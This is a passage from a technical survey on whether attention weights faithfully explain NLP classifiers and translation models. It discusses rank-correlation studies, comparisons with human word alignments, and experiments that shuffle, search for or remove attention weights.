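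### Noise from irrelevant words

Jain and Wallace conceded that irrelevant words might be lowering the correlations. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, give an extreme example using the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One method gives the first six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06, and another gives them the same scores in reverse. Both give "great" a far higher score. The two heatmaps would look almost identical, but 15 of the 21 word pairs are in opposite orders, so τ is −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, is 0.99.

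Jain and Wallace had two answers to this objection. First, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI the only exception. If irrelevant words were the whole problem, they should have lowered that agreement just as much. Second, the averaging encoder's attention weights agreed better with leave-one-out scores, by about 0.375 on average, although the texts contained just as many irrelevant words.

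The comparison with the averaging encoder proves less than it seems to. When the encoder doesn't mix words, deleting word $t$ leaves the other words' hidden states and attention scores as they were. In a two-class model, where $s_t$ is the word's polarity score and $s$ the weighted average, the average changes by

$$s_{-t} - s = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(s - s_t)$$

The attention weight is a factor in this change in output, and also in the gradient when attention is held fixed. A word with a tiny weight therefore tends to get a tiny score on both measures, which helps put even the irrelevant words in a similar order. In a BiLSTM, deleting a word also alters the other hidden states, so the irrelevant words can end up in almost any order.

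Comparing only the top few words would be a better test. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that attention might agree with the other scores on those words, but they saw no obvious way to decide how many to include. Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's correlation, which has the opposite weakness that a single word can dominate the result. In their example, the word "great" accounts for nearly all of the 0.99 correlation.

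### When the other scores disagree too

Jain and Wallace also said that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores should count as ground truth. Suppose, for example, that a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough for the classifier to predict "positive". Deleting one word alone doesn't change the prediction, so both have a leave-one-out score of zero. Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added, give each of them half the credit.

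Bastings and Filippova explain that gradients can fail in a different way, since they may be close to zero in a well-fitted model even for inputs that matter. The two researchers also distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes, from saliency, which is how much the input actually contributed. A plain gradient measures sensitivity. Multiplying it by the word's embedding estimates saliency, and Jain and Wallace's gradient score amounts to the absolute value of this product.

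Deletion can mean dropping the word, setting its embedding to zero or replacing it with a placeholder, and the choice affects the result. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes the same sensitivity to how researchers mask parts of radar images used for flood detection.

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked whether such scores agree with one another. They trained the same kind of BiLSTM as Jain and Wallace and also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They compared attention with five attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the input words: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on those two inputs. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP adapt Integrated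 Gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively, to approximate Shapley values. Because DistilBERT has many attention components, they combined its attention weights across layers.

The table gives the average τ for each dataset. The figures for agreement among the methods exclude pairs in which one method is adapted from the other.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention with the five methods | BiLSTM: the methods with each other | DistilBERT: attention with the five methods | DistilBERT: the methods with each other |
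|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (single texts) | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 (single texts) | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| All five | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

In DistilBERT, attention agreed with the five methods slightly better than they agreed with each other. A low correlation with any one of them can hardly count against attention in that model, since the other methods would fail the same test. SNLI is again an exception among the BiLSTM results, because attention agreed with the other methods as well as any of them did. But this BiLSTM computes attention over each sentence separately, with no query from the other one, so these results provide little evidence about models in which the second text supplies the query.

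For the BiLSTM review classifiers, by contrast, the five methods agreed fairly well with one another on film reviews, while attention agreed less with them. Four of the methods are related, but LIME, which uses no gradients, still had a τ of 0.44 to 0.65 with the others. Jain and Wallace's result holds up reasonably well for this kind of model, which was at the center of the debate.

Even this consensus may depend on details of training. Jukić and colleagues used the same BiLSTM design with different word embeddings. They found a τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT of 0.28 on IMDB and 0.35 on SST, whereas Neely and colleagues had found 0.73 and 0.87. The τ rose when they trained the network to keep its hidden states distinct or close to their words.

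### Is there one right ranking?

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a longer version of the study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) urged researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. In one of their examples, almost every method highlights "technically" in a sentence from a film review, yet the average τ is 0.01. They also doubted that a single ideal ranking exists. If two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, it is unclear which word should rank higher.

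Jukić and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that a trained model can have only one ranking of the words for a given decision, so when two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. The "superb" and "brilliant" example suggests otherwise. The leave-one-out scores of zero and the Shapley values of one half are both correct because they measure different properties of the same model.

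*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this a general rule: disagreement between methods is informative only when they measure the same quantity against the same baseline. Under this rule, much of the disagreement in the table is unsurprising. Some of the disagreement between attention and gradients is also unsurprising, because an attention weight does not estimate how the output would change if the input changed. The paper also cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties.

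Words that carry overlapping information also make rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tested this by making ten variants of a language model, each with a little random noise added to its parameters, and ranking the words of ten sentences by average attention. Of 59 pairs of neighboring tokens, 88% changed order in more than a tenth of the variants. The instability fell to 14.5% among variants made by ordinary fine-tuning.

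Still, a method that disagrees with all the others may deserve suspicion. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two BERT-type classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. No position or token could help with the task, so an unbiased method should rank each position first about equally often. On one of the models, plain gradients strongly favored the start of the sequence. Of the six methods they tested, the one that differed most from the rest was also the most biased. They did not test attention, but the finding gives a little more reason to trust the BiLSTM consensus on film reviews.

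Neely and colleagues at first recommended diagnostic tests instead of agreement. In 2022 they also proposed asking people whether an explanation fits their intuition for the task, which would test the explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

There is little comparable evidence for sequence-to-sequence models. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared explanation methods for summaries of news articles. Attention and DeepLIFT agreed more than any other pair, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64. Spearman's measure usually gives higher values than Kendall's for the same rankings, so the gap between this correlation and the classifier results is smaller than it looks. The correlation also shows only that attention resembles one other method. Attention agreed much less with LIME.

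### Scoring hidden states instead of words

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, examined whether the hidden states with the most attention weight also have the most mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

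They ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight, then pooled the states at each rank across all the test texts. They sorted the states into 50 to 200 clusters and estimated, for each rank, how much a state's cluster revealed about the output. They then compared the order of these estimates with the order of the attention weights, using a version of Kendall's τ that counts mistakes near the top more heavily.

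For a BiLSTM with additive attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, the average correlation was 0.92. Some correlation is expected because the model builds its output mainly from the states with the most weight. But it isn't automatic, since scaled dot-product attention, the form used in Transformers, averaged only 0.45 across encoders. When Wen and colleagues froze the hidden states and retrained the additive attention from scratch, it again gave the most weight to the informative states. The correlations were lower for question answering and entailment than for single texts, the opposite of what we would expect if attention explained paired-text models best.

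The figure of 0.92 does not contradict the much lower ones from Jain and Wallace. It describes the average state at each rank over a whole test set, so it cannot show that the top-ranked word in one review drove that review's label. It also covers only the hidden states, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a full explanation would have to connect those states to the input words.

### Why not use the other scores directly?

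Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients. They argue that a developer who wants to know which words mattered should use a method designed for that purpose, which they call a saliency method. Most such methods take into account the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output. Gradients are also easy to compute, since they take one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

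Bibal and colleagues reply that a model learns its attention weights anyway, so it would be convenient if they could also serve as explanations. They add that the debate has led to attention components designed to be more faithful. These are reasons to improve attention, but not to trust the weights of an ordinary BiLSTM.

The results from Neely and colleagues suggest a better reply, because they show that saliency methods hardly agree in DistilBERT. Bastings and Filippova advise using a saliency method but endorse no particular one, so a developer who follows their advice gets several conflicting rankings. Bastings and Filippova also acknowledge that deleting a word can produce a text unlike any in the training data.

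A narrower version of their argument still holds despite this reply. A developer can delete the word "dull" to see what the model predicts without it, whatever score Integrated Gradients gives the word. The attention weight at "dull" doesn't show this, or anything else about the word alone, once the encoder has mixed in information from the rest of the text. More recently, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that in Transformer text classifiers, explanations based purely on attention did notably worse on its evaluation measures than those based on gradients or Shapley values.

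## Comparing attention in translation with human word alignments

In translation, unlike in classification, attention can be compared with an independent reference, because people can mark which source word each target word translates without looking at the model. Attention often matches these human alignments poorly. A mismatch could mean that the weights misrepresent which words the model used, or that the model used words other than the ones a person would link.

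### Word alignment and its error rate

A word alignment is a set of links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation. A word can have several links or none. As Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, explain, annotators can mark a link as "sure" when it is unambiguous and as "possible" when it is not. Franz Josef Och and Hermann Ney introduced the alignment error rate in 2000 to score a set of proposed links, $A$, against these markings. If $S$ is the set of sure links and $P$ contains both the sure and the possible ones, then

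$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Researchers usually get word alignments from attention by taking the source word with the most weight at each step. For example, a model might translate "Ich habe das Haus gesehen." as "I saw the house."

| English word | Sure link | Possible link | Source word with the most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ich | | Ich |
| saw | gesehen | habe | habe |
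| the | das | | das |
| house | Haus | | full stop |
| full stop | full stop | | full stop |

Three of the five proposed links are sure, and four are sure or possible. The error rate is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 5) = 0.30.

The annotators linked words that mean the same thing without seeing the model, so their links don't record which words it used. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that a system translating a verb may also need the verb's subject and object to choose the right meaning. Using those words would be sensible, but if one of them got the most weight, it would count as an error. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, a heatmap with a low error rate is plausible but may not be faithful.

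Human alignments are made for one particular translation, so most studies feed the model that translation word by word and record the weights. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) warn in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* that this can force a model to produce words to which it assigns low probability. They also let their models translate freely, using automatic alignments as the reference. The German-to-English alignment error fell from 42.8% to 33.6% for a recurrent model, but only from 53.4% to 50.2% for a Transformer.

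### Recurrent models: shifted peaks, nouns and verbs

Koehn and Knowles compared attention in recurrent translation systems with word alignments produced by fast-align, a statistical program, rather than by people. In five of six translation directions, the source word with the most attention matched fast-align's choice for 72.5% to 78.0% of output words. In the sixth, German to English, the figure was 14.9%.

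In the German-to-English sentence that Koehn and Knowles print, every attention peak is one position away from the expected word, although the system's translations were good. They had also seen this shift with other training data and knew of no intuitive explanation for it. From English to German, the same kind of system matched fast-align's word alignments 77.2% of the time.

The encoder may cause this shift. It mixes neighboring words, so the hidden state next to "Haus" may contain everything the decoder needs to write "house". The evidence is mixed. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) found that removing the encoder improved alignments from German to English but worsened them from Chinese to English. Whatever the cause, someone who read the shifted heatmap as an explanation of the output would name the wrong word at almost every step.

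*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compares attention with human alignments of 508 German-English sentence pairs, a set that most later studies also use. Ghader and Monz trained two recurrent systems on 4.2 million sentence pairs. In the first, the attention component had no direct information about where it had attended before. In the second, the result of each attention step fed into the next query. Measured against the human alignments, the error rate was 60% for the first system and 37% for the second, compared with 31% for the statistical aligner GIZA++. The second system also translated better, with a BLEU score of 27.2 against 23.9 on the same sentences.

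This suggests that better alignment goes with better translation, but the pattern does not hold for individual types of word. The table shows how much of the second system's attention fell on the source words annotators linked to the target word.

| Type of target word | Attention on the linked source words |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 73% |
| Nouns | 68% |
| Adjectives | 66% |
| Verbs | 49% |
| Pronouns | 45% |
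| Particles, such as "off" and "up" | 36% |
| All words | 54% |

Annotators linked each verb to only 1.2 source words on average, so their alignments don't explain the spread of attention. When the system wrote a verb, the attention outside the linked words fell mainly on adverbs (16%), punctuation (14%), and auxiliaries, objects and subjects (9% each). Yet the system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. Attention that differed from the alignment also coincided with poor predictions more often for nouns than for verbs.

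Ghader and Monz conclude that a system needs to attend to other parts of the sentence to translate verbs. Their correlations support a weaker claim, that a system can translate a verb correctly without much attention on its German counterpart. The subject and object may have helped, as Ghader and Monz suggest, but the English words already written may also have made the verb easy to guess.

### Transformers: which layer, and at which step

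Each decoder layer in a Transformer has its own attention over the source, with several heads, so researchers have to choose which weights to use. They usually average the heads within a layer. The errors below are for German to English on the 508 hand-aligned pairs and include results from *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019).

| Study | Model | Weights used | Error rate |
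|---|---|---|---|
| Ghader and Monz | Recurrent, with feedback | The only distribution | 37% |
| Ding and colleagues | Recurrent | The only distribution | 42.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | Transformer | Last layer | 53.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Transformer | Best of six layers | 54.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Transformer | Mean error of the six layers | 74.6% |
| Garg and colleagues | Transformer | Fifth of six layers | 32.6% |
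| Garg and colleagues | Transformer | All six layers averaged | 55.8% |

Li and colleagues also aligned the sentences using only how often each pair of words occurred together in the training data. This method had an error of 53.0%, slightly lower than that of the best layer in their six-layer Transformer. Garg and colleagues found a layer with a much lower error in a model of similar design, but its first three layers had errors of 90% or more. A reader with heatmaps from six layers for one translation would need outside evidence, such as human alignments, to know which to trust as an alignment.

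Alignment quality can also change without a matching change in translation quality. When Garg and colleagues trained a larger English-to-German model, its alignment error was lowest, at 42.7%, in the fifth pass through the data, and had risen to 66.5% by the end of training. They then trained a version in which one head also learned to reproduce alignments from GIZA++. This version's alignment error was 19.8%, but its BLEU score was almost the same, at 28.8 instead of 28.7. The other heads could still work as they had before, so good alignment in one head doesn't necessarily show much about how the model translates.

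Part of the error arises because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a decoder computes its attention weights before it chooses the next word. Suppose two translations of a sentence are identical up to some point, but their next words correspond to different source words. The weights at that step are the same for both translations, so they can't match both alignments or explain why the model chose one word over the other. A classifier's weights have the same limitation, since the same weights are used for every class, but a review classifier has only a few classes to separate.

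Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, therefore read the weights one step later, when the chosen word has become the decoder's input. This reduced the German-to-English error from 33.3% to 20.9%, close to GIZA++'s 18.8%. They picked the layer without human labels, by checking which layers of a German-to-English and an English-to-German model agreed best.

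As an alignment method this is a clear success, but the later weights cannot have influenced the word, because the model had already written it. In the same comparison, Chen and colleagues tested a method from Li and colleagues that blanks out one source word at a time and measures the fall in the target word's probability. This method measures a real effect on the output, but its error against the human alignments was 38.1%. Weights that came too late to affect a word matched the human links far better than a direct test of influence did, so an error rate against human alignments is a poor measure of faithfulness. Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment even to rank saliency methods, because the links are ambiguous. They suggest tasks with a clearer right answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

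### Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector

The weights also leave out half of the weighted sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head computes from source position $j$. The position adds $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ to the sum, so they measure its contribution by the length of that product, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.15 on a vector of length 4 contributes 0.6. A heatmap of the weights would highlight the first position, although the second adds more than seven times as much.

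They trained German-to-English Transformers from five random starts and took the best layer for each method.

| Weights read when the target word is | Weights alone | Weight times length |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder's output | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| The decoder's input, one step later | 29.8% | 25.0% |

The correction helps mainly because some tokens, often the marker that ends the source sentence, combine large weights with short vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same combination in BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. For the marker that separates two passages, weight and vector length had a Spearman correlation of −0.69, so a head that gave the marker more weight tended to give it a shorter vector. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Frequent words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their weights were not noticeably different.

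A vector's length is still an incomplete measure of its influence. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the choice of word.

### Attention on the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, asked what the model was doing when its attention missed the right word. They used a Transformer with six layers and four heads per layer, trained on 1.9 million German-English sentence pairs, and the 508 hand-aligned pairs for testing. They sorted the alignment errors of the best layer into five categories:

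- ordinary words aligned to the end of the source sentence
- words with no direct translation aligned to the end of the sentence
- the last pieces of a split word aligned to the end of the sentence (the model breaks rare words into pieces)
- function words aligned to the next content word
- words aligned to some other wrong word

Here the "end of the sentence" means the final punctuation mark or the end marker that follows it. The first three categories made up 60.6% of the errors when the target word was the decoder's output and 38.7% when it was the decoder's input.

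The end marker can receive so much weight despite having no meaning of its own because its value vector has a length of almost zero in every head examined, so it adds almost nothing to the head's output. Of five models trained from different random starts, four had a near-zero value vector for the end marker, and the fifth had one for the final full stop instead. Training apparently requires some token that occurs in nearly every sentence, but it matters little which one.

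A decoder layer adds the output of attention to a vector that represents the translation so far:

$$\text{new vector} = s_t + \sum_j \alpha_{tj} v_j$$

Because the weights must sum to 1, the head cannot give every word a weight of zero. But if nearly all the weight is on a token whose $v_j$ is close to zero, the weighted sum is close to zero too, and the layer passes $s_t$ on almost unchanged, apart from a normalization step. Putting weight on the end marker is thus a way to take little from the source and rely on the target prefix, the words already written. A related pattern in large language models is known as the attention sink.

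In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's main example, the reference translation begins "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen". When the model has to write "gentlemen", the earlier word "ladies" almost determines the choice, and most of the attention goes to the end of the German sentence. To measure how much the source and the target prefix each influenced the prediction, they added a little random noise to the embeddings of the source words and recorded how much the probability of the next word varied, then did the same with the prefix. For "gentlemen", the prefix had a large influence. For the first piece of the surname "Burtone", the model relied almost entirely on the source, since nothing in the English sentence could suggest the name.

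Attention weights can be wrong as a word alignment and still accurately show what the model used. A heatmap that links "gentlemen" to the end marker is wrong about what the word translates, but it correctly shows that this layer took little from the German sentence at that step. To see this, though, the reader has to know that the marker's vector is close to zero, which can't be read from the weights. Rocktäschel and colleagues had suspected something similar in their entailment model, where information could also bypass attention. A single-text classifier without such a bypass has no other source of information, so weight on a full stop in a review needs a different explanation.

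The paper's full title adds that attention weights "Largely Explain Model Predictions", but the paper's evidence for this is weaker than its evidence about alignment errors. It plots source and prefix influence for only one sentence. For the whole test set, it reports how often each type of word put more than half its attention on the end of the sentence. Prepositions and similar words did so 49.1% of the time and numbers 6.8%, which fits the paper's account. But determiners and auxiliary verbs, which also depend heavily on context, did so only 9.4% and 4.5% of the time, less often than nouns at 24%. Some of those nouns may be the later pieces of split words.

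Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the weights on the end of the sentence when extracting alignments, which lowered the error from 47.7% to 39.3%. The remaining weight often favored the right source word, but this doesn't show that the word determined the output. They did not change the weights and run the model again, as later experiments with counterfactual weights in translation do.

The vector $s_t$ already contains information about the source. Lower layers have added their own weighted sums over the German sentence to it, and it also depends on the earlier English words, which were translated from German ones. A layer that takes almost nothing from the source may therefore be passing on what the layers below have collected. The result holds for only one layer at one step, so a word could still depend heavily on the source when the best-aligned layer's attention is on the end marker.

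### Source words and words already written

Li and colleagues measured the influence of source words and earlier target words over whole test sets by blanking them out one at a time. The most influential word was in the source for about 70% of target words and in the translation so far for the other 30%. In German-to-English translation, alignments derived from the effects of blanking out source words had an error of 33.9% for the first group and 65.2% for the second.

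These measurements support the idea that human alignment is the wrong reference for many words, although they are not attention weights. One example is the "a" in "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", which has no matching word in the Chinese sentence and was influenced most by the English "is". Fast-align also did worse on the second group, where its error rose from 22.6% to 38.5%, so some of the difficulty comes from the words themselves and not from the translation model.

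Most heatmaps of translation show only the source and leave out the prefix. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) is a software library that can score both.

In one of their examples, a model translated the English sentence "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with *zijn* ("his") in place of "her". They scored each word by multiplying its gradient by its embedding. Among the English words, "her" had the highest score for *zijn*, at 0.21, and "teacher" had only 0.03. This matches the alignment a person would draw, but it doesn't help explain why the gender is wrong. Among the Dutch words already written, *leraar*, which means a male teacher, scored 0.13. The scores don't prove that *leraar* caused the mistake, but they suggest it may have, and a heatmap of only the English sentence would not include that word.

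## Altering the attention weights of trained classifiers

Altering a trained model's attention weights tests their influence more directly than comparing them with gradients or human alignments. A researcher lets the encoder process a text as usual, replaces the attention weights, and has the output layer make a new prediction from the resulting weighted sum. If a classifier labels a review negative because of the attention weight on "waste", moving that weight to other words should make the prediction less negative. Two teams, working independently, published such experiments in 2019.

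### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tried two kinds of counterfactual weights, which are weights that a researcher puts in place of the model's own. For the first kind, they randomly shuffled the model's weights among the positions of a text 100 times, keeping the hidden states and the output layer the same. They measured the total variation distance (TVD) between each new output and the original, then took the median.

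Shuffling moves the weights among the words without changing their sizes. If a 179-word review has a weight of 0.9 on one word, a random shuffle moves that weight to another word 178 times out of 179. The median change in output across shuffles is therefore roughly the change caused by moving that weight to a typical other word.

Their main example is a film review whose writer considered leaving the theater or sleeping, but watched to the end and concluded "what a waste of time". The BiLSTM put heavy attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the attention weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, the median change was also small for many texts whose largest attention weight was high. According to Bibal and colleagues, Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the shuffling on LSTM classifiers in 2020 and again found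 little change.

The second kind of counterfactual weights comes from a deliberate search. For each text, Jain and Wallace looked for the attention distribution $\alpha'$ farthest from the model's own distribution $\alpha$ that kept the output almost the same:

$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\bigl(\hat{y}(\alpha'),\, \hat{y}(\alpha)\bigr) \le 0.01$$

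In practice they searched for several such distributions at once, rewarded differences among them, and heavily penalized changes in the output of more than 0.01. For the bored viewer's review, the search found weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste" and still give a probability of 0.01. In many texts the JSD came close to its maximum, which means the two distributions put their weight on almost entirely different words. Finding such distributions was only slightly affected by how much the model's attention was concentrated on one word.

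These distributions, which Jain and Wallace called adversarial, are weaker evidence than the shuffling. A search can find different weights that give the same output even in a model whose output depends heavily on its weights. Suppose the model puts all its weight on a word with a score of −3, and two other words have scores of −5 and −1. Putting half the weight on each of those two also gives −3, with none on the original word, although moving all the weight to either one would change the output a good deal. This is the same freedom as in the counting argument. Random shuffles aren't chosen to preserve the output, so when they hardly change it, most of the hidden states would probably lead to much the same prediction.

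The exception was a task in which the classifier reads a hospital discharge summary, 1,858 words long on average, and predicts whether the patient has diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and the search could not find alternative weights far from the originals. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words are nearly decisive for a positive prediction, so the model has to attend to them. When the model predicted no diabetes, the search easily found distant alternatives. This makes sense because no particular word shows that a patient doesn't have diabetes, so it matters little where the weight falls. A heatmap could therefore be a fair guide to a model's positive predictions but useless for its negative ones.

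### Removing one weight at a time

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some weights to zero instead of moving them around. Their tasks had more classes: sorting Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics, and predicting ratings for film reviews (ten levels) and for Amazon and Yelp reviews (five levels each). Half of their models were hierarchical networks like Yang and colleagues', and the other half computed one attention distribution over all the words. In the hierarchical networks, they altered only the final attention layer, which weights the sentences.

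After setting a weight to zero, they divided the remaining weights by their sum to make them add up to 1 again. Otherwise the context vector would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred when the output layer was trained. For example, removing the first of the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

Serrano and Smith deliberately made the test easy to pass. They ignored the encoder and checked only whether the weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the output. Attention that failed this test could hardly rank the words correctly.

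They first removed the position with the most weight, $i^*$, and separately a random other position, $r$. They then compared how far each removal moved the output distribution from the original, $p$, with $q$ standing for the output after a removal:

$$\Delta \mathrm{JS} = \mathrm{JSD}\bigl(p, q_{\{i^*\}}\bigr) - \mathrm{JSD}\bigl(p, q_{\{r\}}\bigr)$$

The difference was positive in the vast majority of texts, so the top position usually mattered more than a random one. Most of the exceptions were close to zero and came from texts where the two weights were nearly equal. But the difference was often tiny even when the top weight exceeded the other by 0.4.

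Removing the top position also seldom changed the predicted class. In the recurrent hierarchical networks, neither removing the top sentence nor removing a random one changed it in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, depending on the dataset. In another 7.6% to 12.2%, only removing the top sentence changed it. In the remaining 2% to 5%, removing the random sentence changed it, whether or not removing the top one did too. Repetition may be part of the reason, since a question about sports can contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. Serrano and Smith were still surprised, because these networks usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

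### Which order changes the decision soonest

A single removal can't show whether the top few positions are important together. Serrano and Smith therefore removed positions one after another, from the most attention to the least, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks the positions well, few removals should be enough. Finding the smallest sufficient set would mean trying every subset, which is impractical, so they compared attention with three other orders:

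- a random order
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, largest first
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

For each of the 16 models with an encoder, removing weights in gradient order changed the decision sooner than removing them in attention order in at least 62% of texts, setting ties aside. Attention order usually did better than a random order. The comparison excludes texts whose predicted class never changed, even with every weight removed.

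An invented two-class example shows what attention lacks here. A positive review has four sentences, each with a score for "positive", as in the earlier four-word example. Each sentence's gradient is proportional to its score.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Score for "positive" | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start is slow. | 0.40 | −1 | −0.40 |
| The jokes are very funny. | 0.35 | 2 | 0.70 |
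| The ending is superb. | 0.15 | 2.5 | 0.375 |
| It is too long. | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |

The weighted sum is 0.575, so the prediction is "positive". Removing the sentence with the most attention, about the slow start, raises the sum to 0.975 / 0.60 = 1.63 and makes the prediction more confident. In the attention order, the decision changes only after three removals. In the gradient order, removing the superb ending first lowers the sum to 0.24, and the second removal changes the decision. In the product order, removing the jokes first lowers the sum to −0.125 / 0.65 = −0.19, which changes the decision immediately.

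The real models behaved much like this on the first removal. In all 24 models, including eight without an encoder, removing the position ranked first in the product order changed more decisions than removing the one ranked first by attention. Removing the position ranked first in the gradient order changed fewer decisions than attention's in 14 of the 24. The attention weight therefore carries information about a position's effect, but not about the direction in which the hidden state there pushes the decision.

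This also means that the ranking test favors orders that take the predicted class into account. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might instead pick out the positions that push hardest towards any class, in which case it would score worse on their test. The slow start in the example does influence the rating. Still, people usually read a heatmap as showing the reasons for the model's decision, and the test is fair for that use.

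The same method would be hard to apply to translation. Serrano and Smith expect that, with thousands of possible next words, almost any change to the weights could change the top word, so a changed decision would be little evidence of a position's importance. They would need some other threshold for a meaningful change in the output.

### How much of the text each hidden state takes in

Serrano and Smith trained each type of network with three encoders. The table describes the networks with a single attention distribution over all the words.

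| Encoder | What each hidden state takes in | Accuracy on Yahoo Answers | Accuracy on Amazon | When the decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | The whole text | 75.5% | 56.6% | Often only after removing a large share of the words |
| Convolutional | The word and two neighbors on each side | 73.1% | 54.4% | Much sooner |
| None | The word alone | 72.3% | 50.2% | Sooner still |

In the recurrent networks, removing the few words with large weights often did not change the decision until many words with tiny weights were also removed. In the Amazon network without an encoder, by contrast, more than half of the words had to be removed in at most 12.4% of reviews, whichever of the four orders was used. Without an encoder, the attention order also did about as well as the gradient order or better, though the product order was often better than both.

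Decisions were probably harder to change with a recurrent encoder because the encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over the hidden states of many others. Serrano and Smith compare this with the attention peaks that Koehn and Knowles found one word away from the expected position in translation. Repetition in the texts would not by itself explain the difference, because the texts were the same with and without an encoder.

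However, the comparison is imperfect because the networks without an encoder were less accurate. Even a random order changed their decisions sooner, which suggests that many of their predictions were close calls. Jain and Wallace's results agree with the main explanation, since attention performed better in their tests when the encoder did not mix the words.

So when altering a recurrent classifier's attention weights barely changes its output, the highlighted word may have been unimportant, or it may have been as decisive as "dull" could be in the second row of the four-word example. This test cannot distinguish between the two cases, because the encoder processes the word whatever the attention weights are.

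### Could the model have produced the other weights?

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but raised two objections to the counterfactual weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first objected that the attention weights depend on the rest of the model. A trained component computes them from the hidden states, and it was trained together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace disconnected this component and supplied their own weights for each text separately. They had not shown that any model would produce those weights, let alone that a single model would do so for every text. They also had not measured how much attention varies between ordinary models that differ only in their random initialization, so it was unclear how unusual the adversarial weights were. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models with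 different attention.

This is a good objection to one of Jain and Wallace's claims, that the adversarial heatmap is an equally plausible explanation of the output. A heatmap is supposed to describe what the model did, and the model did not attend to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter first made the argument in a blog post. Jain and Wallace then revised their paper, and in the revised version they concede that the attention component may be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

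The shuffling result still holds because it measures how much the output depends on where the weight lies, given the hidden states the encoder produced. It doesn't require the shuffled weights to be an alternative explanation. Someone who says that the review came out negative because the model focused on "waste" implies that the output would have been different with the focus elsewhere. For this review, that is mostly false, whether or not the model would have focused elsewhere by itself. Serrano and Smith's rankings also still hold, because they don't require the altered weights to be explanations either.

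### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection is that finding another explanation does not refute the first. They argue that people offer attention as *an* explanation, not as *the* explanation. As the counting argument shows, many weightings are bound to produce the same output from a binary classifier, but the model still used one of them.

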